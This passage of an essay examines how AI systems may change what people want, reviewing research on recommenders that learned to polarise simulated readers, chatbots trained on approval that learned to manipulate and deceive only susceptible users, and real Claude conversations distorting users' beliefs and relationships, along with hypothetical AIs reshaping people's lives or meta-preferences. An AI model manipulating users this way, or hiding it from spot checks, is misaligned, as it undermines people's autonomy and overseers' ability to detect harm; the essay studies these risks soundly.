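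Love is probably less stable than politics in this sense, because living apart from someone for decades can end it even if nobody wants it to. Suppose the AI's goal is happiness, and Stephen's happiness would be 5 at home, 6 on Mars while he still loves Helen, and 8 on Mars once he has stopped. An ordinary optimiser compares 8 with 5 and moves him. With a path-specific objective that treats his love as delicate, the AI has to assume that he goes on loving Helen, so it compares 6 with 5. It still moves him, and his love fades as before. The path-specific objective would have saved the marriage only if missing Helen made Mars worse than home, say 4 against 5, because moving him would then make him happier only if his love ended. The AI's forecast of quick happiness suggests that Stephen's case is more like the first.

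Carroll and colleagues show that the problem arises even when the system scores everything by a person's earlier preferences. They adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will urge him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. The system scored well by leading him into that life, and his change of mind was a side effect that added nothing to its score. Carroll and colleagues compare several objectives for handling changing preferences and find serious drawbacks in each.

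Designers could treat relationships as delicate, along with preferences. The AI would then get no credit for happiness that Stephen owes to new company, so it would lose most of its reason to give him the verthandi. But it would also get no credit for introducing two lonely people who would like each other.

Much of the influence that people want would disappear in the same way. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing how people think and feel may be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The smoker who disapproves of her own craving might ask a system to help her lose it. If the system has to score its plans as though the craving would continue, it gives no credit for removing the craving and may just keep her supplied with cigarettes. Her designers could exempt the craving because she asked for the change. They would then have to decide which requests to trust, including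 requests from people whose wish to change was itself influenced by the system.

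## What experiments show about AI systems changing what people want

The scheduling system in the example of Ruth and her violin is hypothetical. To show that a real AI system had changed what people want, a study would have to compare the system's users with similar non-users, and ask both groups about their preferences some time after the use had stopped. Most studies measure something easier, such as what people believe right after a conversation or how much time they spend with friends. Both can change while preferences stay the same. For example, a man who sees his friends less because he stays up late talking to a chatbot may still want to see them as much as before.

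All the systems in these studies work through words, pictures or sound, so any change they cause is indirect.

### Simulated users with simulated tastes

The earliest experiments used simulated people. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a simple simulated news site that makes 30 recommendations to a reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" reader starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule, loosely based on studies of social media, that articles from the opposing side strengthen a reader's preference for their own side. The recommender was not given this rule, but learned by trial and error which recommendations got the most clicks in the long run.

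The recommender learned to exploit the rule. With a left-wing reader, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify his politics. It spent the second quarter mostly showing him right-wing articles that he was unlikely to click on, and the second half showing him left-wing articles, which he now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers and didn't try to polarise the centrist, since no article would have that effect on him. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for a third of the session and then kept to the most successful source, got about as many clicks. Even so, repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy.

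This shows that a standard learning method can find such a strategy if one exists. It doesn't show that opposing articles polarise real readers, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that rule themselves.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect unwanted shifts in users' preferences before a recommender is released. They simulated users whose tastes change with what they see, and used the changes under random recommendations as a rough proxy for having no recommender. A recommender trained for long-run engagement pulled the simulated users' tastes towards the same point. One that looked only one step ahead did so to a lesser degree. On their measure of unwanted influence, the long-run recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the one-step recommender, which scored 40 per cent worse than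 a system penalised for pushing tastes off their natural course. They wrote that the extent of recommenders' unwanted influence on real people's preferences had "yet to be measured".

A site's own records are a poor way to measure changes in what its users want. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that when a recommender gets better at predicting someone, it may have learned that person's tastes, the tastes may have changed, or the recommender may have trained the person to behave in ways that suit it. The clicks could look the same in each case. They add that some changes are welcome. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. Researchers therefore also need to ask people about their meta-preferences, meaning which preferences they want to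 have. They should preferably ask before people use the system, since Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might change meta-preferences too.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found something similar in chatbots. Language models trained to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. That makes the problem easy to miss, because someone who checked 30 conversations at random would have a better than even chance of seeing no susceptible user.

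### What happens when the users are real

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) have since looked for the same pattern in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic, they used Anthropic's model Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that his beliefs are false, his value judgements don't reflect his own values, or his actions don't fit his values. Because transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, they mainly rated the potential for each problem, from none to severe. They also looked for signs that a problem had occurred, such as a user acting on a delusion or expressing regret.

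| Problem | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the chatbot | None detected |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in ten thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

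The middle row of the table is the closest to a change of values, but the blank result is weak evidence that no such change occurred. The method depends on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would have nothing to complain about, just as Ian doesn't complain about his neighbour. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point, comparing the process to how people can lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later.

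Their definition also leaves out much of what happens to Stephen. They say that someone who values lasting friendships can be fully empowered even if distance makes them hard to keep. By that standard, Stephen is not disempowered on his first night on Mars, because he knows where he is and why, and still acts on his values. The study was designed to detect a chatbot that talks people out of their values, and would not detect an AI that rearranged their lives.

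It does bear on the worry about training on approval, because it found that real users sometimes reward the kind of influence that Williams and Carroll's simulated users rewarded. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were still above average where there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted or made judgements against their own values, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret.

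Whether this makes chatbots worse depends on how companies use the ratings. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used an Anthropic preference model to choose the best answer. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the model, which suggests that, at least on these prompts, it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowerment.

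The rated conversations also showed more potential for disempowerment in late 2025 than a year earlier. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbots had changed or different people had started leaving ratings. They studied only single conversations with one company's product, and their classifier made mistakes, although over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's.

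In some of these conversations, Claude told users that their partners were "toxic" or "narcissistic" and that they should leave, and it wrote messages that users sent to partners and relatives word for word. Several users regretted sending them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A message that ends a relationship may later change what the sender wants, as a move to Mars might, but the transcripts end too early to show whether this happened.

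### Out-arguing the debating champions

Persuasion experiments can establish causes better because researchers decide who talks to whom. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

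| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Top scorers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About the same as the coached debaters |

As the last row shows, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. If so, many people may have changed their beliefs but not their values. For example, a man who learns that a policy would shorten hospital queues may start to support it because he always wanted shorter queues. The ratings came straight after the conversation, so they don't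 show how long the shift lasted.

In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. A donation is harder to dismiss than a rating on a scale, though the donors may likewise have cared about children all along.

These results support part of the argument about senders who can find whatever works. The highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. But the AI in the controlled pair was 99 per cent sure of changing Ian, whereas about half of the opponents in the experiment held out, even though they were only being asked to change their minds about a policy.

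### Company from a machine

Love and friendship are closer to the story than policy is, but the evidence about them is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

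At the end of the four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain either change, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. The randomised comparisons showed only small differences. People assigned to personal topics were a little lonelier at the end than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned to either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed.

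People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose friends had stopped calling might have talked to the chatbot more, in which case loneliness would explain the heavier use. Average use was also only about five minutes a day, far less contact than living with a verthandi would involve.

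*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the site intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year on. At the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The links are weak. One standard deviation more intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and one standard deviation more time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a drop in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity.

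The chatbot may not have caused even that. Zhang and colleagues measured both chatbot use and time with people in the second survey, so they can't show which changed first, and nearly two-thirds of the original users did not answer it. The way people described their chatbots is more suggestive. Among the 331 who were still using them, 173 had mentioned companionship at the start and 217 did so a year later. Some of them may have come to want a companion after first wanting a tool. But this count leaves out the 108 people who had quit, and there was no comparison group.

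Nor is the evidence on companions all bad. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, describes a six-week study in which a wellness chatbot improved students' well-being compared with students who did not get it. It also describes an experiment in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer. (The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may account for some of the difference.)

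The reports most like the story come from interviews in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) with young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman said that talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Another participant had become less concerned with finding love with a human being. A third, used to constant validation, felt less able to comfort other people. The first two describe changes in what they want, and the first is a small version of what the AI predicts for Stephen. But these are self-reports, and nobody knows how the woman would have felt about her boyfriend without the app.

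### Liking it less and wanting it more

One large randomized experiment measured something like a preference. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of an open language model, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

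| What participants reported, on 100-point scales | Warm versions compared with cold ones | How it changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Sadness rose in both groups, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher | The feeling declined in both groups, faster with warm versions |
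| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher at the end, allowing for where people started | Measured only at the start and end |

Kirk and colleagues found no improvement in loneliness, social connection, depression or anxiety from the warmer versions. They interpret the results as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", which also happens in addiction, when people pursue something more as they enjoy it less. About 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more person to show it.

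Among these studies, the finding on people's intention to seek AI companionship comes closest to showing that an AI system changed what people want. People were randomly assigned to different versions of the AI, so the version probably caused the difference in intention. The difference also took more than one conversation to appear. In a second trial, 1,506 people talked to the AI once, and the warm versions had no detectable effect on their intentions a month later.

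Still, the difference could have arisen partly because the cold versions put people off. Ruling that out would require a group who used no AI. Participants in the month-long trial ended up keener on AI companionship than those who had talked to the AI once, but Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two trials at random. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Stigler and Becker could explain wanting a chatbot more while enjoying it less the same way they explain addiction, without any change of taste.

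More importantly for Stephen, someone can come to want an AI companion more without wanting a person less. A widow might start looking forward to her evening chat and still miss her husband as much as before. The chatbots had no effect on social health, which gives no sign that they took anyone's place, although a few minutes a day for a month would be unlikely to do so.

### An experiment that would follow the whole path

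These studies show that AI systems can change attitudes and some behaviour through conversation, and that a chatbot's manner can affect how much people say they want its company. The claim that an AI could change deeper preferences by changing someone's relationships is still an inference from two separate bodies of evidence. People who use chatbots heavily tend to spend less time with other people, and the studies of roommates and army squads suggest that people's companions affect what they do and what they say they value. Combining these findings is risky because nobody has followed the same people through both steps. For example, a man who gives up some company for a chatbot may lose touch with the acquaintances he cared least about and stay just as attached to his wife.

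The studies have also mostly tested shallow preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. An intention to use a companion app is a want or a goal. Stephen's promise to Helen is a commitment, and none of these experiments tested whether an AI system had weakened one.

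A trial could do so by recruiting people who have a partner or close friends and telling them that the study might affect those relationships. The researchers would give half of them an AI companion for six months and the other half an activity that involves no AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) made a similar comparison between people who talked to the companion chatbot Replika and a group who used no AI. The researchers would then take the companion away. Six months later, they would ask everyone how much they wanted to be with their partner or friends, and offer choices that require giving something up, such as a weekend together or a sum of money.

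The comparison group is essential because love and friendship often fade without any influence from an AI. The wait matters because a change may not last, and the change in the Norwegian recruits did not. Participants would also have to say at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome, so that a shy man who hoped to need his only friend less would not be counted as harmed. Kanwal and Tran cite considerable evidence that asking people about their preferences can shape those preferences, so both groups should get the same questions on the same days.

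The researchers could also test whether any change came through changes in relationships by arranging a weekly evening with partners or friends for half of each group. Suppose that, compared with people who had no AI, attachment to a partner fell by 10 points among companion users without these evenings and by 3 points among those with them. Lost company would then seem to account for about 7 of the 10 points, and the conversations themselves for the rest. If attachment fell equally with and without the evenings, lost company would probably not be the cause.

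An ethics committee might reasonably refuse a trial that gives people a product to see whether it ends their relationships. A trial that pays half of a group of existing users to stop using it for six months would be easier to approve. This would show whether their interest in other people recovers, though it could miss any change that had become permanent before the trial began.

The size of the trial would depend on whether companions change many people a little or a few people a lot. If a companion lowered attachment by 30 points in 2 per cent of users and did not affect the rest, as the simulations of susceptible users suggest it might, the average would fall by only 0.6 of a point. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A smaller trial could work only if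 the researchers could predict fairly well who was susceptible and recruited those people.

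## Whether preferences before or after the change should judge it

On the night before the AI acts, Edwin and Ian would both refuse the change, but years later neither would want to go back. Each man would call the change a disaster while he still loved his wife, and a stroke of luck once he loved the neighbour. He would be sincere both times and need not have any facts wrong. This happens whether the AI changes his desires directly or indirectly, so anyone who judges the change by preferences at a single moment has to give the same verdict on both men. That verdict would be that the AI wronged them both if the earlier preferences count, or that it did them both a favour if the later ones do.

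Carroll and colleagues describe an everyday version. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Perhaps it should obey, since that is what she now wants. But suppose the assistant's makers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it had learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approving of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

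### One marriage, several judges

One could judge a change by the preferences a person had at the start, those he has at the end, those he has at each moment along the way, or those he would have if fully informed. These standards can lead to different conclusions even in a very simple case.

The eighteen years after the AI's decision can be divided into three stretches of six years. While a man loves his wife, he rates a stretch with her at 8 and a stretch near the neighbour at 1. Once he loves the neighbour, he rates a stretch near her at 10. Edwin comes to love the neighbour overnight, and Ian does so after the first stretch.

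| Whose preferences judge | Leave him at home | Edit him, like Edwin | Resettle him, like Ian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man at the start | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| The man at the end | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| The man at each moment | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |

Before the change, the man wants the AI to leave him alone, but afterwards he is glad that it didn't. He then gives even Ian's miserable first stretch a 10, because he thinks that any years near the neighbour were well spent. Neither set of preferences gives a reason to prefer one route over the other. Judging each moment by the preferences held at that moment favours the edit, because it spares Edwin the six years of missing his wife. By that standard, Ian's resettlement is worse than leaving him at home, though it would be better, by 41 to 40,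 if he lived for five stretches instead of three.

The table has no row for the informed man because it isn't clear how information would affect his scores. If somebody told Ian beforehand exactly how content he would be in the settlement, he could believe it and still want his marriage. If he learned afterwards that an AI had chosen his neighbour, he might still love her. Ian before the change and Ian after it could know all the same facts and still disagree, because information only removes disagreements that rest on ignorance or error.

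### What each judge gives an AI reason to do

A standard that seems reasonable for looking back on a life may be a bad one for a system to optimise. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that designers could give a system whose actions affect people's preferences.

| What the system tries to satisfy | What it has reason to do |
|---|---|
| The preferences people have at each moment | Make people easier to satisfy |
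| The preferences they end up with | The same, while ignoring all their earlier objections |
| The preferences they started with | Keep them acting on those preferences, even after they change their minds |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | Follow the natural course of change, without improving on it |
| The preferences they have at each moment, without altering their natural course | Very little, in many cases |
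| The preferences they have now, ignoring the future | Influence them in ways that pay off at once, such as clickbait |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Whatever that set favours, which may include moving people away from it |
| Every set of preferences they could come to have, by doing at least as well as inaction on each | Nothing, if those sets conflict enough |

Judging a system by people's final preferences is the most dangerous of these options. If each moment is judged by the preferences Bob has at that moment, the system that turns him into a conspiracy theorist has to show him three conspiracy theories before it comes out ahead. If only his final preferences count, it comes out ahead after the first. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer only after reading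 it, when it may already have flattered them.

Judging a change by people's initial preferences seems safer but can lock those preferences in. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences when he approved of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, though he might otherwise have come to question them. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, and later recovers, the system has an incentive to convert him again. Retraining it periodically may not help, because if Bob still believes in them, he will ask for more of the same.

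The last objective in the table gives everyone a veto, including any version of a person that the system could produce. It would protect Edwin and Ian, since the husband scores either change at 3 and staying at home at 24. But if a smoker wants to quit, and the AI could turn her into somebody who loves cigarettes more than her health, that possible version of her can block the help she wants now.

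Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story in such an example, while keeping all the numbers the same, can change our intuition about what the system should do. If Bob's system pushes him into painful physiotherapy that he hates at first and later values, many people would want it to continue. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone which preferences should have authority. We need to know something about the change itself, or find a principled way to combine the preferences from before and after it.

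### Becoming someone who disagrees with you

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people face this problem whenever an experience both teaches them something they couldn't have learned otherwise and changes what they care about. Her examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire case, friends who have already changed say that they love it and would never go back, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires. Paul concludes that nobody can make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each life and comparing how good it would be. She suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become.

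The contented men on Mars are in the same position as the vampires. A new arrival can learn from their reports that he will probably be content too, but not why he should trust the standards by which they judge. The AI's forecast has the same limit, however accurate it is. Paul's solution also requires the person to make the choice, and the AI never offered Edwin or Ian that choice. Her argument applies equally to direct and indirect changes, because a bite, a drug or a baby can each be transformative.

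Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, offers a way to combine the judges in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). One of his cases is a woman who must choose between training as a police officer and training as a conservation officer, and who knows that either job will pull her values towards its own. Pettigrew thinks she should consider her past, present and future selves together and take a weighted average of how good each of them thinks a given life is. With one earlier and one later set of preferences, the formula is

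value of a life = w × (earlier score) + (1 − w) × (later score)

where w is the weight of the earlier preferences. If Edwin stays at home, his preferences never change, so his life is worth 24. If the AI edits him, his life is worth 3w + 30(1 − w). The two are equal when w is two-ninths, or about 22 per cent. If the husband's preferences get more weight than that, the AI should leave him at home.

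Pettigrew gives past selves some weight as well, partly because later selves benefit from sacrifices that earlier ones made. Suppose that every year of Edwin's life since the wedding counts equally. He has been a loving husband for fifteen years and would live another eighteen after the edit, so his preferences as a loving husband get 45 per cent of the weight, easily enough to count against the edit overall. If he had 53 more years to live, their share would fall to about 22 per cent, and the balance would favour the edit. An AI that stops people ageing, as Yudkowsky's does, can therefore make the future long enough to outweigh almost any past.

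On this way of counting, the route matters only because it affects timing. Ian keeps loving his wife for six years in the settlement, which raises the husband's share to 64 per cent and makes the resettlement look worse than the edit.

An AI could also overcome the husband's objection by making the changed man more enthusiastic. If the changed man scored each stretch at 100 instead of 10, the husband would need about 93 per cent of the weight to keep his marriage. Designers could prevent this by limiting every self to the same scale, say 0 to 10, but they would be denying that some people can care more than others about how their lives go.

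A more basic difficulty is that Pettigrew wrote for people deciding about their own lives, and he gives them considerable freedom to set the weights. An AI that decides for Edwin has to choose whose weights to use. If it had asked Edwin, he might have given no weight to the preferences of a version of himself who didn't love his wife.

### Changes that people steer for themselves

Another approach is to judge the change by how it came about rather than by which preferences are better. Ammann (2023) began a series of essays on this problem by arguing, in *1. Premise one*, that people's values are malleable. She then argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, whatever the values are. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, even if it governs badly.

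Three of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between. She judges the changes by how far the person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it.

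This standard doesn't depend on whether a change is direct or indirect. The cult's drugs are direct and its persuasion is indirect, and Ammann objects to both because they take control of the process away from Elsa. Edwin had no control. Ian had slightly more, since he could turn down an invitation to supper, but he couldn't leave the settlement and didn't know there was a process to redirect. A patient who orders a gradual edit of her own brain and keeps a switch to stop it has more control than either of them, even though the edit is direct.

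Daniel's case also differs from Ian's because Daniel was already working towards a value he only partly understood. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. Daniel's earlier preferences favoured the change, so they never really conflicted with his later ones. Ian had no such partial understanding when it came to his neighbour.

A switch that stops the process protects a person only while they want to use it. In his first year, Ian would have stopped the change if he had known about it. By the fifth year, he might have let it continue even if he had known everything, because his desires had mostly changed. It would help to give the switch to someone the AI isn't changing, such as his sister, as long as the AI couldn't influence her too.

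The standard also rules out some changes that people may have good reason to want. It would exclude a single irreversible treatment that a smoker might choose to end her craving, because she couldn't redirect it halfway through. It would also rule out pressing a button that made all of humanity peaceful, unless everyone had somehow taken part in the decision. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes forbid changes that would have been good, and she presents it as a starting point. She also warns against preventing legitimate change, as a system would if it held Charlie to his old patterns of thought. A rule about methods has an advantage here because it doesn't require anyone's values to stay the same.

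### Asking people how they may be changed

Ammann's standard is the same for everyone, but people differ in which changes to themselves they would accept. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (*Recognising the importance of preference change*, 2022) therefore want AI designers to learn people's meta-preferences, including their "preference-change preferences", which are about the method of change. A man might be happy to become more religious but want it to happen through reading and prayer, not through drugs or a recommender system.

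Philosophers and economists usually define a person's informed or idealised preferences as those she would have after calm reflection, with all the facts, plenty of time and nobody pressing her. Franklin and colleagues argue that these preferences are not a neutral standard, because choosing calm reflection as the test already depends on a meta-preference that the person may not share. Some people think they know best what they want when they are in love or angry. If the later Ian says he learned what he wanted on the night his neighbour sat up with him, anyone who insists on judging the change by calm reflection is overruling him.

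On this approach, whether direct and indirect change are morally the same depends on the person. Someone with depression may prefer a pill to having her doctor rearrange her friendships, and another patient may feel the opposite. An AI that respected both patients would favor the direct route for one and the indirect route for the other. The method makes no difference in Edwin's and Ian's cases, because each man would have refused both.

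The AI would have to ask people what they prefer. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person prefers and how rational she is. A woman who smokes every day may like smoking, or she may hate it and be unable to stop. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, so an observer can't choose between them without assuming something about what rational people do.

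Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also tell users what it thinks they like, so that they could say whether they want to like it. Both ideas would help with guilty pleasures, which people enjoy while wishing they didn't. They would help less with methods that nobody has imagined. Before the AI searched through a million possible neighbours, Ian had no reason to consider whether anyone should be allowed to do that to him.

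Meta-preferences can also be weak or foolish. Someone may vaguely wish to like opera but strongly dislike sitting through it, and Franklin and colleagues say the wish shouldn't automatically take priority.

### Standards for the AI instead of the person

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether an AI should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, often for a particular situation, so preferences are a poor basis for deciding what an AI should do. Once a person's preferences change or conflict, the AI can't work out how to act just by trying to satisfy them. They would rather hold each AI to standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people affected. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would have to do what a good assistant does.

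This explains what is odd about the AI in Ian's case without first deciding whether Ian before or after the change is right. A good assistant who books a man's travel doesn't use the job to end his marriage, by any method. But a role's standards can also allow one way of changing desires and forbid another. A psychiatrist may prescribe a drug that changes how a patient feels but shouldn't pick her boyfriend, while a matchmaker may introduce her to a man but shouldn't drug her. What counts as overstepping for an AI depends on the job people have given it.

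Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also challenge the assumption that the AI can add up scores across different situations. An assistant that follows its user's instructions and tries to maximise its total score over time has reason to steer the user towards instructions that are easy to carry out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest leaving gaps in the assistant's ranking, so that it compares plans for the same sequence of instructions but never ranks one sequence against another.

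The same idea could apply to preferences, though they don't propose this. The AI could compare different lives for a man who goes on loving his wife, and different lives for a man who comes to love his neighbour, but it could never conclude that 30 is better than 24. It would then have no reason to turn one man into the other, or to avoid doing so by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

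Kanwal and Tran try to combine several of these standards in a proposal called constructive alignment. They accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and they set limits on how the systems may do so. A system may try to improve a person's well-being only if it avoids setting her immediate wants against her deeper values, leaves her able to endorse the result, keeps its influence within bounds, and doesn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

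Edwin's edit could pass most of these tests. His wants and values agree, he believes nothing false about his marriage, and he endorses his new life. The endorsement test is especially easy for an AI to pass, because Kanwal and Tran apply it using the preferences the person ends up with. His protection therefore depends mainly on the limit on influence.

That limit applies to the gap, added up over time, between the person's preferences and those he would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention. Suppose each man's love for his wife falls by 60 points. Edwin is 60 points from the baseline in each of the first six years, for a total of 360. Ian moves 10 points further away each year, for a total of 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 60 = 210. A limit of 300 would forbid the edit and allow the resettlement. But an edit made in six equal yearly steps would also total 210, so the limit depends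 on the timing of the change and not on whether the change is direct.

Kanwal and Tran want to limit the speed of change too. Their formula doesn't quite do this, because it caps how far a person may be from the baseline at any one time. A cap of 60 would let an AI move Edwin all 60 points overnight. They could fix this by capping how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor, and they admit that "no intervention" is a bad baseline for someone whose life is already heading towards addiction or violence. Somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements, and they say their framework doesn't settle this.

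### If the AI changes the meta-preferences first

Any standard that relies on meta-preferences has a weakness, because an AI that is allowed to change Ruth's tastes only in ways she approves of can start by changing what she approves of. Ashton and Franklin concede this but don't know how easy such a change would be.

Suppose Ruth says in January that she doesn't mind her tastes changing as long as she starts the change herself. By April, the AI has persuaded her that acting on a good suggestion counts as starting it herself. By August, she thinks it's enough that she would have agreed with a suggestion, even if nobody makes it. In September the AI changes her work rota, and over the next three years she stops caring about the violin. Each step satisfied the rule she accepted at the time, but in January she would have rejected the last one. Adding a rule about how her meta-preferences may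 change only moves the problem up a level, since the AI could change that rule next.

One reply is that meta-preferences are hard to change. Ashton and Franklin observe that a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they also cite chronic illness as an experience that can change even meta-preferences. And the fact that meta-preferences withstand restaurants is weak evidence that they would withstand an AI that has years to work and can predict a person's responses. Their stability means the AI needs more time and resources to change them, a requirement that would stop many human manipulators and perhaps some commercial recommenders.

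A better reply is to bind the AI to the meta-preferences people had before it could influence them, so nothing it did to Ruth after January would loosen her rule. This stops the regress, but it also stops people from revising their meta-preferences. Someone who grew up distrusting all psychiatry may later want to try antidepressants, and the AI would have to hold her to her old view. She could have added a clause that let her change her mind, but then the AI would again gain from changing it for her, and a broader clause would give it more room to do so. Children who grow up with such systems will never have had meta-preferences that the systems couldn't influence.

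Designers could also extend Farquhar and colleagues' method to meta-preferences. This would remove the AI's incentive to change Ruth's rule, though the rule could still drift as a side effect of years of conversation.

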